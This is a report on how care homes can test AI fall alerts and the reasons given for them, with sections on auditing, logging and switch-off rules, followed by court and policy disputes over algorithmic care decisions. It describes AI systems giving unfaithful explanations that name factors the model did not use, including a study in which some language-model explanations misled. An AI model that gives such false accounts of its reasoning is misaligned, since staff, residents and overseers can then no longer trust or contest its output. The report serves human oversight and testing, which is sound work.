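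*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* shuffled the factors in an explanation and the contributions attached to them, then showed the results to doctors without telling them the explanations were faulty. An operator could also try this with care staff. If staff made the same decisions with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the operator would know that the explanations were not affecting their decisions.

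## How a care organisation checks the system and its explanations

An operator needs to check whether the recommendations are accurate for its own residents, whether the explanations are faithful, and whether staff understand them and act well. A system can pass one check and fail another. The fall score that depended on how often staff opened residents' notes could be accurate and still come with a false reason. A scorecard's explanation is faithful even if its weights came from hospital patients and are wrong for the home's residents. Staff might respond to an accurate, faithfully explained alert by waking the resident every hour, which would leave her tired and probably no safer.

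Each check needs its own evidence. Incident forms show whether residents fell after an alert. To test whether the explanations are faithful, somebody has to change a record and see what the software does. A manager has to ask staff what they understand. A care organisation can do all of this without seeing inside the model, if the supplier cooperates a little.

### What operators and regulators do now

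No care home or home care agency appears to have published its own test of whether its system's explanations are faithful. Operators mostly describe rules about data and about who has to approve the output.

*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) summarises discussions in England held by the Social Care Institute for Excellence, a charity that advises the sector, in July and August 2026. The institute spoke to four technology suppliers and two sector partners, and 54 people from councils and adult social care joined a group session. Contributors said that AI was arriving faster than policies, legal advice and assurance. They supported keeping a "human in the loop" but asked what meaningful review looks like in a busy service. The paper lists how much auditing AI outputs need as an open question.

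Lacey presents this as a briefing, not as formal research. Most of the people in the group session worked with councils, which have lawyers and information governance teams. If councils don't know how much auditing is enough, the manager of a forty-bed care home is unlikely to know either.

American senior-living operators have started to write rules for AI, and Senior Housing News described the approach of three companies. Priority Life Care limits health information to approved tools and asks suppliers how they store data, whether they train models on it and what happens to it when the contract ends. Distinctive Living requires staff to review AI-generated work and keeps clinical decisions under "qualified human oversight". Solera Senior Living restricts what each employee can see or change through an AI tool. None of the supplier questions in the article concerns error rates or the reasons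 for a tool's recommendations.

These companies don't yet depend much on predictions about residents. Priority Life Care uses AI for reports on occupancy, sales and staffing, Distinctive Living has no predictive AI running across its homes, and Solera's scheduling tool is still in development. Their rules may suit those uses but would not be enough for a fall alert, because requiring a person to review every output only works if that person can tell a good output from a bad one.

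Some nursing home companies now build their own AI systems. Cascadia Healthcare's president told Skilled Nursing News that nothing would take away staff's ability to make the decision, but the article describes no method for checking the software's output. An operator that builds its own AI also has no outside supplier to ask for test results.

The AI Airlock is the nearest thing Britain has to official testing of explanations. In this scheme, companies try out medical AI alongside the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). The products tested were for hospitals, GPs and clinics, but several of the scheme's methods would work in a care home.

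### What to get from the supplier

England has two safety standards for health software, and both also cover social care. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, DCB0129 applies to the company that makes the software and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses it. The company has to manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. The organisation has to assess the risks again in its own setting, because a product that is safe on a hospital ward may not be safe in a home with no nurse.

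Care organisations currently have to "have regard to" the standards, which is weaker than having to comply. NHS England expects future versions to use stronger powers. But the NHS guidance for adopters already tells them not to adopt technology that fails to meet the standards. A consultation on revising both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*.

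Suppliers advertise their compliance with standards. CareDocs (2026), which sells digital care records, announced in July that it had met DCB0129, one of the requirements for a place on an NHS list of assured products. A manager can learn from this that the company has a process for managing risk, but not how often a fall alert is wrong or whether the reasons given for it are faithful. The focus groups in NHS England's review called AI governance a critical gap, wanted stronger monitoring after installation and thought the standards were not adequately enforced.

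An operator can still make good use of DCB0160 by treating a bad explanation as a hazard. The home's list of hazards could include "the alert names a factor the model did not use" and "a worker withholds a tablet after reading that a sedative raised the score". The home then has to write down how it would prevent each one.

Before signing, the manager should ask for:

- the supplier's safety case, which is its argument, with evidence, that the product is safe enough for its stated use
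- the number of residents, falls, alerts and missed falls in each test, with separate figures for residents with dementia
- a list of the data the model uses and what it does when some are missing
- a description of how the software produces its reasons, whether from the model itself, an attribution method, a template or a language model
- the results of any tests of those reasons, including failures
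- the name of any language model inside the product, and of whoever decides when to change it
- a test copy of the system, notice of updates and a way back to the previous version

In Research in Practice's *Developing ethical AI for social work*, experts described suppliers who claimed their products could predict or decide but had no evidence of reliability or error rates. The briefing advises commissioners to require this evidence, along with explainability, before they buy.

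Some suppliers will offer an explainability statement, a plain-language description of how their system reaches its results. In MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, which is not formal policy, participants asked for a standard template because current statements often lack detail. A good statement would help with staff induction, but it describes the system in general, so it can't show that the reason given for a particular recommendation was the real one.

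### Running the system silently

In silent running, the system processes real data and stores its output without showing it to staff. The next step is to compare the stored output with what actually happened, according to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*.

Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did a six-month silent run of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports that the model made a prediction at each of 1,052 admissions and that clinicians could not see the predictions. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes another silent run in the NHS, the results of which went into the hospital's DCB0160 safety case. According to a review cited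 in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, there is no formal guidance on how to conduct a silent run, so a care home has to make its own plan.

Take an invented home with 60 residents, three of whom fall in a typical week. The supplier reports a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that the system flags 80% of the residents who go on to fall. It also reports a specificity of 85%, meaning that it leaves alone 85% of those who don't. An average week would look like this:

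| | Fall that week | No fall that week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2.4 | 8.6 | 11.0 |
| No alert | 0.6 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| Total | 3.0 | 57.0 | 60.0 |

Of the 11 alerts, 2.4 come before a fall, so about 22% are right in that narrow sense. The supplier could truthfully advertise that its product predicts 80% of falls, even though nearly four in five alerts would not be followed by a fall. If only one resident a week fell, the product would give 0.8 true alerts and 8.9 false ones, and about 8% would be right. The percentage depends heavily on how often residents fall, so a home can't use another home's figure.

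Whether 22% is good depends on the alternative. Choosing 11 residents at random each week would include an average of 0.55 who fell, so the system does much better than chance. A fairer comparison is with the senior care worker's judgement. Each Monday during the silent run, she could list the 11 residents who worry her most. If her list catches as many falls as the software, the home has evidence, before paying for a full contract, that the software may not improve on her judgement.

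A short run gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. In eight weeks, the home would see about 24 falls. If the system flagged 19 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 79%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 91%. A home with 20 residents and one fall a week would see only eight falls in that time. If the system flagged six of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 41% to 93%.

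A silent run can also expose faults unrelated to prediction. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* includes missing data, delays and the frequency of alerts among the things to measure, and says that the model should stay unchanged throughout. The home might discover that the bathroom sensors send no data on Sundays, or that a sedative prescribed on Monday doesn't affect the score until Friday.

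The supplier's laboratory results are no substitute for checking the system in use. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a silent run of TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and writes the notes. One safety feature greatly reduced content outside the tool's purpose in artificial tests but had no significant effect in real use. Its makers had designed the feature to stop people from manipulating the system, which real clinicians weren't trying to do.

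Residents get the same care as before while the system stores warnings that staff never see. Some managers may feel uneasy about this, but nobody knows whether the warnings are worth following until the run ends. However, if the home is testing an alarm for someone who is already on the floor, it should keep its existing alarm working during the test.

The silent run is also the last chance to measure the alerts before staff responses affect the results. Suppose that after the launch, staff prevent half of the falls the system predicts. The number of falls that follow an alert then drops from 2.4 to 1.2 a week. This lowers the share of alerts that look right from 22% to 11%, and measured sensitivity from 80% to 67%, even though the system is helping to prevent falls. After the launch, the home should therefore also track the total number of falls, which in this example drops from 3 to 1.8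 a week.

### Changing one fact at a time

To test the explanations, the home needs a copy of the system that accepts invented residents and doesn't send alerts to staff. The tester enters a record, notes the score and the reasons, then changes one fact and enters the record again. The table uses the invented fall scorecard. The starting record has a new sedative, more night-time toilet trips and a recent fall. Together they give a 47.5% risk and an alert that lists all three.

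| Change to the record | What should happen | What would be a bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the sedative | Risk drops to 21.4% and the alert disappears | The text still mentions a sedative |
| Remove the extra toilet trips | Risk drops to 26.9%, and the alert stays but no longer names them | The risk stays at 47.5% |
| Add missed meals | Risk rises to 57.4%, and the text may add the meals | The text names the meals but the risk doesn't move |
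| Change the resident's name, or how often staff opened her notes | Nothing | The risk moves |
| Reword a daily note without changing its facts | Nothing | The risk or the reasons change |

If the score changes but the reasons don't, the explanation either leaves out something that matters or comes from a fixed template. If the reasons change but the score doesn't, the software may be writing them from the resident's record without using the model. The tester needs to see the score itself, not just the word "high".

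The tester also has to change the fact everywhere it appears in the record. A sedative may appear in the medicines list, Monday's daily note and the handover sheet, and a system that reads all three will still find it if she deletes only one mention. The altered record should still describe a person who could exist. Testing five changes to each of 20 starting records takes 100 tests, or five hours at three minutes per test.

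Entering the same record several times will show whether the answer is stable. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes a test in which AutoMedica put 1,000 questions, ten times each, to SmartGuideline, its tool for looking up clinical guidelines. The wording varied, but on two automatic measures the answers were 94% and 97% similar in meaning. For safety messages, a home needs a person to read the differences rather than relying on such a score, because "hold back the tablet" and "do not hold back the tablet" are nearly identical as text.

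Small changes in wording can also affect the system's output. SmartGuideline answered a question about signs that a patient with a leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". Dozens of people write a care home's notes, some in a second language, so the test records should include several ways of saying the same thing.

Ten repeats are better than five. If the software gives a different reason one time in ten, the check will miss it 59% of the time with five repeats and 35% with ten.

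The Airlock's work on OncoFlow, which suggests treatments to teams of cancer specialists, shows how easily a check on explanations can miss whether they are true. The project set out to verify explainability by asking whether the reasons were clear, comprehensible and consistent, but a false reason can be all three. The developers used SHAP and LIME, another attribution method, to see which parts of a medical report the model had relied on. This gives some evidence of faithfulness, but participants in MHRA's workshop pointed out that these methods rely on models that themselves need explaining.

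Clinicians then reviewed OncoFlow's output to judge whether it was meaningful and trustworthy, which is a test of plausibility. The developers also surveyed 16 clinicians, 75% of whom rated understanding the AI's reasoning as "extremely important". This is a good reason to test the explanations, but the survey did not test them.

### Asking staff what they would do

A manager can check whether staff understand an alert by showing them one from a past case and asking what they would do first, and why. The manager should also ask what would make them doubt the alert. Before the first session, a nurse should write down which answers are safe and which are dangerous, so that nobody adjusts the standard afterwards to suit the replies.

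About a dozen people should take part, including night staff, an agency worker and someone who reads English as a second language. Half the cases could leave out the system's reasons. If staff give the same answers either way, the reasons aren't helping them decide. One or two cases should contain a deliberate mistake, such as toilet trips recorded in the room next door.

The Airlock collected ratings, which are quicker to gather. Of 19 trainee GPs who tried SmartGuideline, 83% felt that its answers had moderate or strong explainability, but MHRA acknowledges that this didn't establish how much explanation a clinician needs. Such a figure is even less useful to a care home, because a worker who calls an alert "very clear" may still do the wrong thing. Participants in the regulator's workshop wanted careful testing with end users, and one argument was that a little knowledge can make people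 overconfident.

Testing a sentence on twelve people can show that it is badly worded, but can't prove that it is safe. Even if none of them misreads the line about tablets, as many as 22% of all staff could still misread it. The manager should treat a wrong answer as a fault in the wording and keep it out of the worker's appraisal. Otherwise, the next worker will say what she thinks the manager wants to hear.

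### What to log and how much to audit

Once the system is live, a log lets the home connect what staff saw with what they did and what happened next. EU law will require operators of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but those may not record what staff did. A useful log has these entries:

| Entry | Who fills it in | Why the home needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and score | Software | To know what staff had to act on |
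| Explanation exactly as shown, and whether anyone opened it | Software | A language model may write different reasons if asked again |
| Records and sensor readings behind the score | Software | To find data that belong to someone else |
| Version of the model, the message templates and any language model | Software | To connect a change in results with an update |
| Action taken | Care worker | A tap on "accept" doesn't mean that anyone went to the room |
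| Reason for an override | Care worker | To tell "the facts are wrong" from "nobody was free" |
| Outcome | Manager, from incident forms | To count falls after an alert and falls without one |

OncoFlow's developers logged recommendations, users' interactions and source documents, each with its own identifier, so this is technically feasible. The care worker should have to make only two entries, both by tapping an option, with space for an optional comment.

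The invented home would receive about 570 alerts a year. A senior who audited two a week, chosen at random, would audit about 100 a year, which would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each. She can check whether the stated facts are true by looking up whether the resident fell on Sunday and whether the toilet trips were that resident's. To find out whether a fact affected the score, she has to remove it from the record and run the record through the test copy.

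If the senior tests 30 alerts and finds no unfaithful explanation, the true rate of unfaithful explanations could still be close to 10%. At that rate, there is a 4% chance that all 30 explanations would be faithful (0.9 to the power of 30), so the result is good evidence only against rates above about 10%. After 100 alerts with no unfaithful explanation, the limit falls to about 3%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of alerts tested, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300.

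In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, about 7% of explanations from leading language models misled the models that read them. A 30-case audit of a system with that rate of unfaithful explanations would find no failures about one time in nine. If the senior found one failure among the 30, the true rate could be as high as 15%. These figures assume that she recognises every unfaithful explanation she tests. If her method catches only half of them, the 15% upper limit doubles.

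This arithmetic works only if the alerts are a random sample. The home should also check alerts that staff have complained about, which will probably reveal more faults per hour of checking, but it should count them separately. Falls that came without an alert need their own review, because no sample of alerts will include them. The invented home would have about 31 such falls a year, few enough to examine every one. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare*, suggest reviewing near misses too, though nobody has yet tested their proposals.

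#### Why override rates mislead

The share of alerts that staff override is easy to calculate from the log but hard to interpret. It may be low because the alerts are good, because staff accept them without thinking, or because accepting takes one tap while overriding requires a written paragraph. It may be high because the system is poor or because the team is short-staffed with two people off sick.

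In the Airlock pilot, a monitoring dashboard called FAMOS tracked how often staff at two hospitals, in Leeds and Glasgow, agreed with AI readings of chest X-rays. Agreement rose over time in Glasgow and stayed fairly level in Leeds. The summary of MHRA's report describes the Glasgow pattern as over-reliance, but the detailed account says only that the rise may suggest automation bias, and adds that the analysis was unfinished and that a single reader could have driven the trend.

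The readers also differed. Glasgow had four trainees who sometimes worked at night, while Leeds had three experienced radiographers and one trainee, all working office hours. The Glasgow trainees may well have relied on the AI when they were tired. They may also have become better at reading X-rays and so agreed with the AI more often for good reasons. We can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

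A care home will learn more from the reasons for overrides than from their number. Ten overrides marked "facts wrong" in one corridor suggest a faulty sensor, while ten marked "no time" suggest a problem with the rota. For draft care plans, MHRA's second report mentions two indirect signs of attention: how long people spend on a review and how much they edit. A manager who approves a four-page plan in 40 seconds hasn't read it, even if the log records a human review. The report also warns that people may check less carefully as a tool proves reliable.

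### Updates and switching off

The home should keep its test records and run them through any new version before staff see it. NHS England's Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts summaries when patients leave hospital, took a similar approach in the second phase of the Airlock. Its plan covered changes to the language model, the model's instructions, the reference data and the monitoring. Each type of change had to pass set checks, meet the required standard and get human approval before it could go ahead.

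Care homes will rarely be able to block an update unless their contract allows it. Where it does, the new version could run silently beside the old one for two weeks. The home would learn little about accuracy from six falls in that time, but it would easily notice a jump from 11 alerts a week to 20.

Language models make this harder because the supplier often rents the model from another company, which may alter it. Companies in the Airlock said the resulting changes in behaviour were hard to trace to a particular event. The home should therefore rerun a few test records every month, even if nobody has announced an update. It should also retest when its own practice changes. For example, the risk changes if the senior stops reviewing each alert before it reaches the care workers.

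The home should write its rule for switching the system off before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend it. Some faults justify stopping at once, such as sensor data attached to the wrong residents or a message that tells staff to withhold medicine. Others need a numerical limit, but MHRA found no settled method for setting such limits in its pilot. Its second report also warns that a change can be statistically detectable without mattering to patients.

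Suppose the invented home decides to stop the system after any week with more than 15 alerts. A system that is working properly would exceed that limit by chance about once every four months. Requiring two such weeks in a row would make unnecessary stops much rarer, though not as rare as they would be if the weeks were independent, because a resident who sets off an alert one week is likely to do so the next. The limit should also depend on how many alerts staff can manage. If they have time to respond to 12 a week, a steady 14 is a problem even if the system is performing as the supplier promised.

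The home can switch off part of the system rather than all of it. If the score does well in the silent run but the reasons fail the changed-record tests, the home can hide the reasons and tell staff that no reliable explanation is available. If one resident's sensor is faulty, it can suspend only her alerts. Someone on every shift, including nights, needs the authority to switch off all or part of the system, and staff need to know which checks to go back to. The same plan would work if the supplier went out of business, which Research in Practice asks commissioners to consider.

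### When the supplier refuses or the home is small

None of these checks requires the supplier's code, which makes trade secrecy less of an obstacle. A supplier may still refuse to provide a test copy because it fears a competitor could use it to work out how the model works. The home could then offer to sign a confidentiality agreement, or have the supplier run the tests while the manager watches. The home should choose the test records, since a supplier would tend to pick ones the system handles well.

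If the supplier refuses all of this, the home can still do a silent run, question its staff and keep a log. It can't tell whether the explanations are faithful, so staff should see a note on the screen that nobody has checked whether the reasons shown are the real ones.

Small operators will find these checks harder. A clinical safety officer has to be a registered clinician, and many care homes don't employ one. An agency with ten clients will never see enough falls to measure the system's sensitivity. But in one afternoon, its manager could enter five test records, remove the main factor from each to see whether the explanation changes, and ask three care workers what they would do after reading the explanations. This would reveal explanations that are only fixed templates, or sentences that staff misread.

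Sharing results would help more. If ten homes with 20 residents each pooled their eight-week silent runs, they would have about 80 falls to analyse. If the system flagged 64 of them, the plausible range for its sensitivity would narrow to between 70% and 87%. Pooled figures can hide one home where the sensors are in the wrong place, so each home would still have to check its own data. Lacey found that people valued learning from each other, but that the ways they did so were inconsistent and sometimes relied on individual initiative.

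National monitoring could eventually replace some of a home's own checks. In September, a commission set up by MHRA published its recommendations, the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). They include continuous monitoring of medical AI in real use and public access to safety information, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation*. The government has not yet responded. MHRA can regulate AI systems only if they are medical devices, so a home that buys its fall score as a general safety aid would still have to check it alone.

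## Explaining and contesting a recommendation after the fact

A home can do all these checks and still make a wrong decision about someone. Suppose the man in room 14 fell on his way to the toilet after the decorator had put his bathroom sensor back in the wrong room. Three months later, his daughter asks why nobody was helping him at night.

A recommendation is contestable if the person it concerns, or someone acting for them, can find out what it was based on, raise an objection with someone who can change the resulting decision, and get an answer while it still matters. European law gives people a right to an explanation of only a few such decisions, but relatives can ask about any of them.

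The care worker on the night shift needed a reason to act before morning, so her alert could leave out missed meals, which hardly affected the score. The daughter needs to see every fact the system held about her father, because a fact that added nothing to his score may be the one that was wrong. She also needs the rule that turned those facts into a score, and the name of whoever decided how to respond to the score.

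An explanation given after the fact has to describe what the system and the staff knew at the time of the recommendation. If software writes a new explanation from today's records, it may mention a fall that happened after the recommendation.

### Four systems that staff could not explain or change

The systems in these four disputes affected how much care people received or how long an insurer paid for it, so more was at stake than in a weekly fall alert. Three used fixed rules that a person could in principle have worked through on paper. Only nH Predict, the American insurance tool, appears to use machine learning. Readable models of the kind Rudin recommends would therefore not have prevented most of the trouble, which arose because officials withheld the rules, explained them badly or barred staff from departing from them.

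#### Home care hours in Arkansas

The ARChoices programme in Arkansas pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing. It is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes. The state's nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, but in 2016 the state replaced their discretion with an algorithm, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). A nurse still visited every year and asked 286 questions. Software then sorted people into levels of need, each with a standard number of hours, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

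This was a fixed formula, yet nobody seemed able to tell clients why their hours had changed. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, recalled nurses saying that the computer had decided. The state court plaintiffs alleged that their hours had fallen by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

The state had reasons for the change. Federal officials had approved ARChoices on the understanding that it would use an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. They later told the state it could not let nurses set the hours at their discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

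Ethel Jacobs, an elderly client, took the state to federal court. During the trial, De Liban asked one of the system's designers, Brant Fries, to work out her category from her assessment. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The software company had installed a version that left out diabetes, and nobody at the agency had noticed. (Fries later disputed that using this version was an error.)

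In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas upheld the plaintiff's complaint about the state's notices but rejected her claim about missing standards. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit in *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the judge ordered the state to explain reductions in plain terms and to be as specific as practicable about the person's health.

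The state court case was about a different kind of notice. In May 2018, a judge banned the formula until the state adopted it properly, because the public announcement had not described the change in method. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the state passed a new rule, the judge lifted the ban that October, and a different method replaced the formula in January 2019. Neither court ruled that the formula measured people's needs badly.

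Three people then sued over the replacement, which also runs a nurse's answers through an algorithm. The state had cut off or reduced their care while they were appealing, which it admitted but called a mistake. In 2023 it settled for $460,000 and agreed to change its notices and to continue care automatically during an appeal unless the person opts out, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

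#### Disability budgets in Idaho

Idaho used a formula to set individual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In K.W. v. Armstrong, a lawsuit filed in 2012, some of these adults alleged unexplained cuts of up to 42%, according to Courthouse News. The state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *ACLU Seeks Statewide Due Process Protections*. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, represents the plaintiffs. The state later offered to share the budget information with 12 residents if they kept it confidential, but they refused, the Associated Press (2016) reported.

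An assessor filled in a scoring booklet, and a formula produced the budget from the scores. Richard Eppink, the ACLU's legal director in Idaho, said even the officials who heard appeals regarded the result as "beyond my authority and my expertise", according to *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan.

In March 2016, the US District Court for the District of Idaho went further than the Arkansas courts by finding the tool itself unreliable and arbitrary, as well as the notices inadequate. The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* reports that a settlement that year gave people copies of their assessments, including the scoring booklet, and required notices to explain changes better.

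Secrecy became an issue again when Idaho considered a new assessment tool whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing its manual. A judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout an appeal "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Judge rules against Idaho Medicaid program* (2023). In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out its orders. The ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) reports that the state was still choosing a new tool in September 2025, more than 13 years after the lawsuit began.

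Eppink argues that a system fails if the people it affects can't understand it. Fries finds this argument strange. He thinks a complex formula can match care to need more closely, and points out that his washing machine isn't simple either. But the owner of a washing machine can see whether the clothes are clean, while Jacobs could not tell from her hours that the software had used the wrong calculation. Fries had advised giving people some room to adjust the results, but he says Arkansas ignored this advice.

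#### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

An assessor interviews older Australians who want government-funded home care and records details such as their mobility, cognition and daily living. The Integrated Assessment Tool turns the answers into scores and uses rules to put the person in one of eight funding classes, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*. HelloCare (2025) reported that the government department responsible insists this process is rule-based and not artificial intelligence.

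Since 1 November 2025, assessors have been able to override the class only in a few defined circumstances. A May 2025 guide had said they could adjust the result. However, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026), a Senate inquiry heard that the government's decision to remove this power dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide.

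The department's case is partly legal. Officials must set classes by the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules, according to an internal note in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). Aged care minister Sam Rae also told parliament that the algorithm relies on assessors recording their advice first (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Fixed rules can also protect people, because people with the same answers get the same class whichever assessor visits.

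Consistency is little help to someone whose circumstances the rules did not anticipate. According to complaints and press reports, the tool has assessed some people as needing less support than they were already receiving, though no court has ruled on these claims. HelloCare (2026) reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman has been investigating and that the opposition put forward a bill in June 2026 to restore the override.

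The department has chosen instead to let assessors reopen and amend an assessment. Critics call this a workaround in The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. The change will help if an assessor ticked the wrong box. But if every answer is right and the class still seems wrong, the assessor could change the class only by altering a true answer. The record would then show a false reason for a decision that might well be fair.

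#### nH Predict and nursing home stays

nH Predict estimates what care a patient will need, how long the patient will stay and the date of discharge, according to Longreads. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group, which sells Medicare Advantage plans, a private form of the public insurance for older Americans. Unlike the three formulas, nH Predict is described in court papers as an AI program, though UnitedHealth has not published enough detail for outsiders to check how it works.

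In a 2023 lawsuit, patients and families allege that the companies used nH Predict to deny care in breach of their insurance terms, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026). The plan documents stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*. The insurer has said it uses the tool only as a guide.

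The most serious allegation about staff comes from the health news site STAT, which reported that managers had set clinical employees a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. If the goal applied to each patient, an employee could depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours. Employees could still have formally disagreed with a prediction, but they would have had little room to act on that disagreement.

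No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In March 2026, a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over some or all of the documents in six of seven categories, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could add a new defence, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

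Nursing home patients may die before their appeals are decided. Chris Comfort, the chief operating officer of a palliative care hospital in New York, told Ross and Herman of STAT that Medicare Advantage appeals could last up to two and a half years for patients expected to die within three months. Continuing care during an appeal, as Arkansas agreed to do, protects these patients far better than a clear explanation given after they have died.

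### What older adults want from an explanation

Van Leersum, whose Dutch study of care professionals produced the layered explanation, also interviewed 28 older adults about AI and what it should explain to them. Views differed on whether explanations are necessary or undesirable, and some favoured collaboration. Most participants argued for some form of joint decision-making.

Van Leersum concludes that older adults see explainable AI as both a technical matter and an arrangement between people and machines. This helps explain the preference for joint decisions. Unlike a printed list of factors, a person can answer a follow-up question, consider something the system left out and agree to do things differently. The four disputes suggest another reason for the preference, since people who learn the grounds for a decision only afterwards may have to go to court to correct them.

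The participants described their views and expectations, and van Leersum recommends studying explanations in real use. An operator can still act on the main finding with little effort. Before the fall system went live, a care worker could have asked the man in room 14 how often he got up, whether he wanted help and whether he would mind someone looking in. His answers might have exposed the sensor mistake in its first week. A resident who doesn't want to hear about scores should be able to leave them to someone he trusts.

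### Who answers for a wrong decision

The SSSC, Scotland's workforce regulator, says in its principles that workers, not the AI, are responsible for their actions and decisions. This looks unfair when we consider the Australian assessor, who can't change the funding class even if she is sure it is wrong.

The regulator has a good case, though. A resident who has come to harm needs a person to answer for it, since software can't apologise or lose its registration. If "the computer decided" were an acceptable excuse, staff would have less reason to look at the resident for themselves. Workers can also do most of what the principles require. A worker should use only tools her organisation has approved, never rely on AI as her only source of information, and report problems to her manager straight away. The SSSC addresses workers because it registers them individually, and nothing in the principles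 excuses their employers.

A worker who can't tell when a recommendation is wrong, or isn't free to reject it, is responsible for little beyond what she saw, wrote down and reported. Whoever barred her from overriding the system is responsible for cases where overriding it would have helped. In June, HelloCare (2026) quoted the Australian minister as saying, "An algorithm is just a process." If so, the people who adopted the process are responsible.

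Staff are not always solely responsible even for the facts they enter. De Liban found an Arkansas assessment in which the assessor had recorded no foot problems because the client was an amputee. The answer was literally true, though a good assessor might have added a note. The form's designers should also have foreseen the case, and a note would have changed nothing if the formula ignored it.

A human signature also doesn't show that anyone had a real choice. Insurers say people ultimately review their decisions, but Amy Killelea of Georgetown University told KFF Health News that it is unclear what counts as "meaningful human review". The same article cites a ProPublica investigation that found doctors at the insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each payment request. Cigna says it doesn't use AI to deny claims, but no one can weigh a case in that time, whatever software is involved.

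Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, interviewed 13 UK social work professionals, five of them on the front line. All 13 were averse to algorithmic decision systems, though they were interested in AI that would reduce their paperwork. One said frontline workers felt that managers had sold them technology as a solution before and it hadn't worked. The sample came through a professional association. Four of the five frontline workers had had little contact with AI, so their aversion probably comes more from earlier technology. Even so, staff who already expect to be let down are unlikely to accept sole responsibility for the next system.

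The man in room 14 is a harder case for the Scottish principles, because the system gave no recommendation for anyone to check. If the care worker heard him get up six times and did nothing, she has to answer for that. If she was helping someone else behind a closed door, the manager has to explain why nobody tested the sensors after the decorator left.

Hindsight can make either of them look careless. When a fall follows an alert, the alert may seem like an unmistakable warning, although it indicated only about an even chance of a fall. A fair reviewer therefore asks what a sensible colleague would have done with the information, time and authority available that night.

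### What a record needs months later

The home can answer some of the daughter's questions from its routine log of alerts, explanations and staff responses, but it needs a fuller record to reconstruct the decision, or the lack of one. Her father's only risk factors on the invented scorecard were a new sedative and extra toilet trips, and the system had data only on the sedative.

| What to keep | What it would show for room 14 |
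|---|---|
| Every fact used, as it stood that night, with its source | New sedative, from the medicines list. No extra toilet trips, from a sensor identified by its serial number |
| The score, even without an alert | 14.2%, below the 25% threshold |
| The rule in force, and any manual needed to read it | That week's scorecard, with its weights |
| The previous result | 4.7%, before he started the sedative |
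| What staff knew from other sources | A daily note about his getting up at night |
| Who could act, and what limited them | Two care workers, no nurse, four residents with alerts |
| What the home told him and his family, and any objection | No mention of the fall system before his fall |
| Later corrections, with the original kept | Sensors found in the wrong rooms, score recalculated |

The serial number matters because without it the log would list only "bathroom sensor, room 14" and appear correct. The manager can use the number to trace the readings to the wrong room, add the missing toilet trips to the old record and recalculate the risk. The result is 28.9%, which would have set off an alert.

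She can then tell the daughter that the home's mistake hid a warning. She can't say the warning would have prevented the fall, because staff might have been busy or he might have refused help. The correction also affects the woman in room 12, whose score included his toilet trips. Her estimated risk falls from 47.5% to 26.9%, which is still high enough for an alert, but her family should hear about the mistake too.

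Many systems would store nothing about room 14, because the score never crossed the threshold. A family can challenge a missed warning only if the home keeps low scores as well as high ones. Comparison with earlier results also helped in Arkansas. After the federal ruling, the state began giving people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment, so they could see where to look for a mistake.

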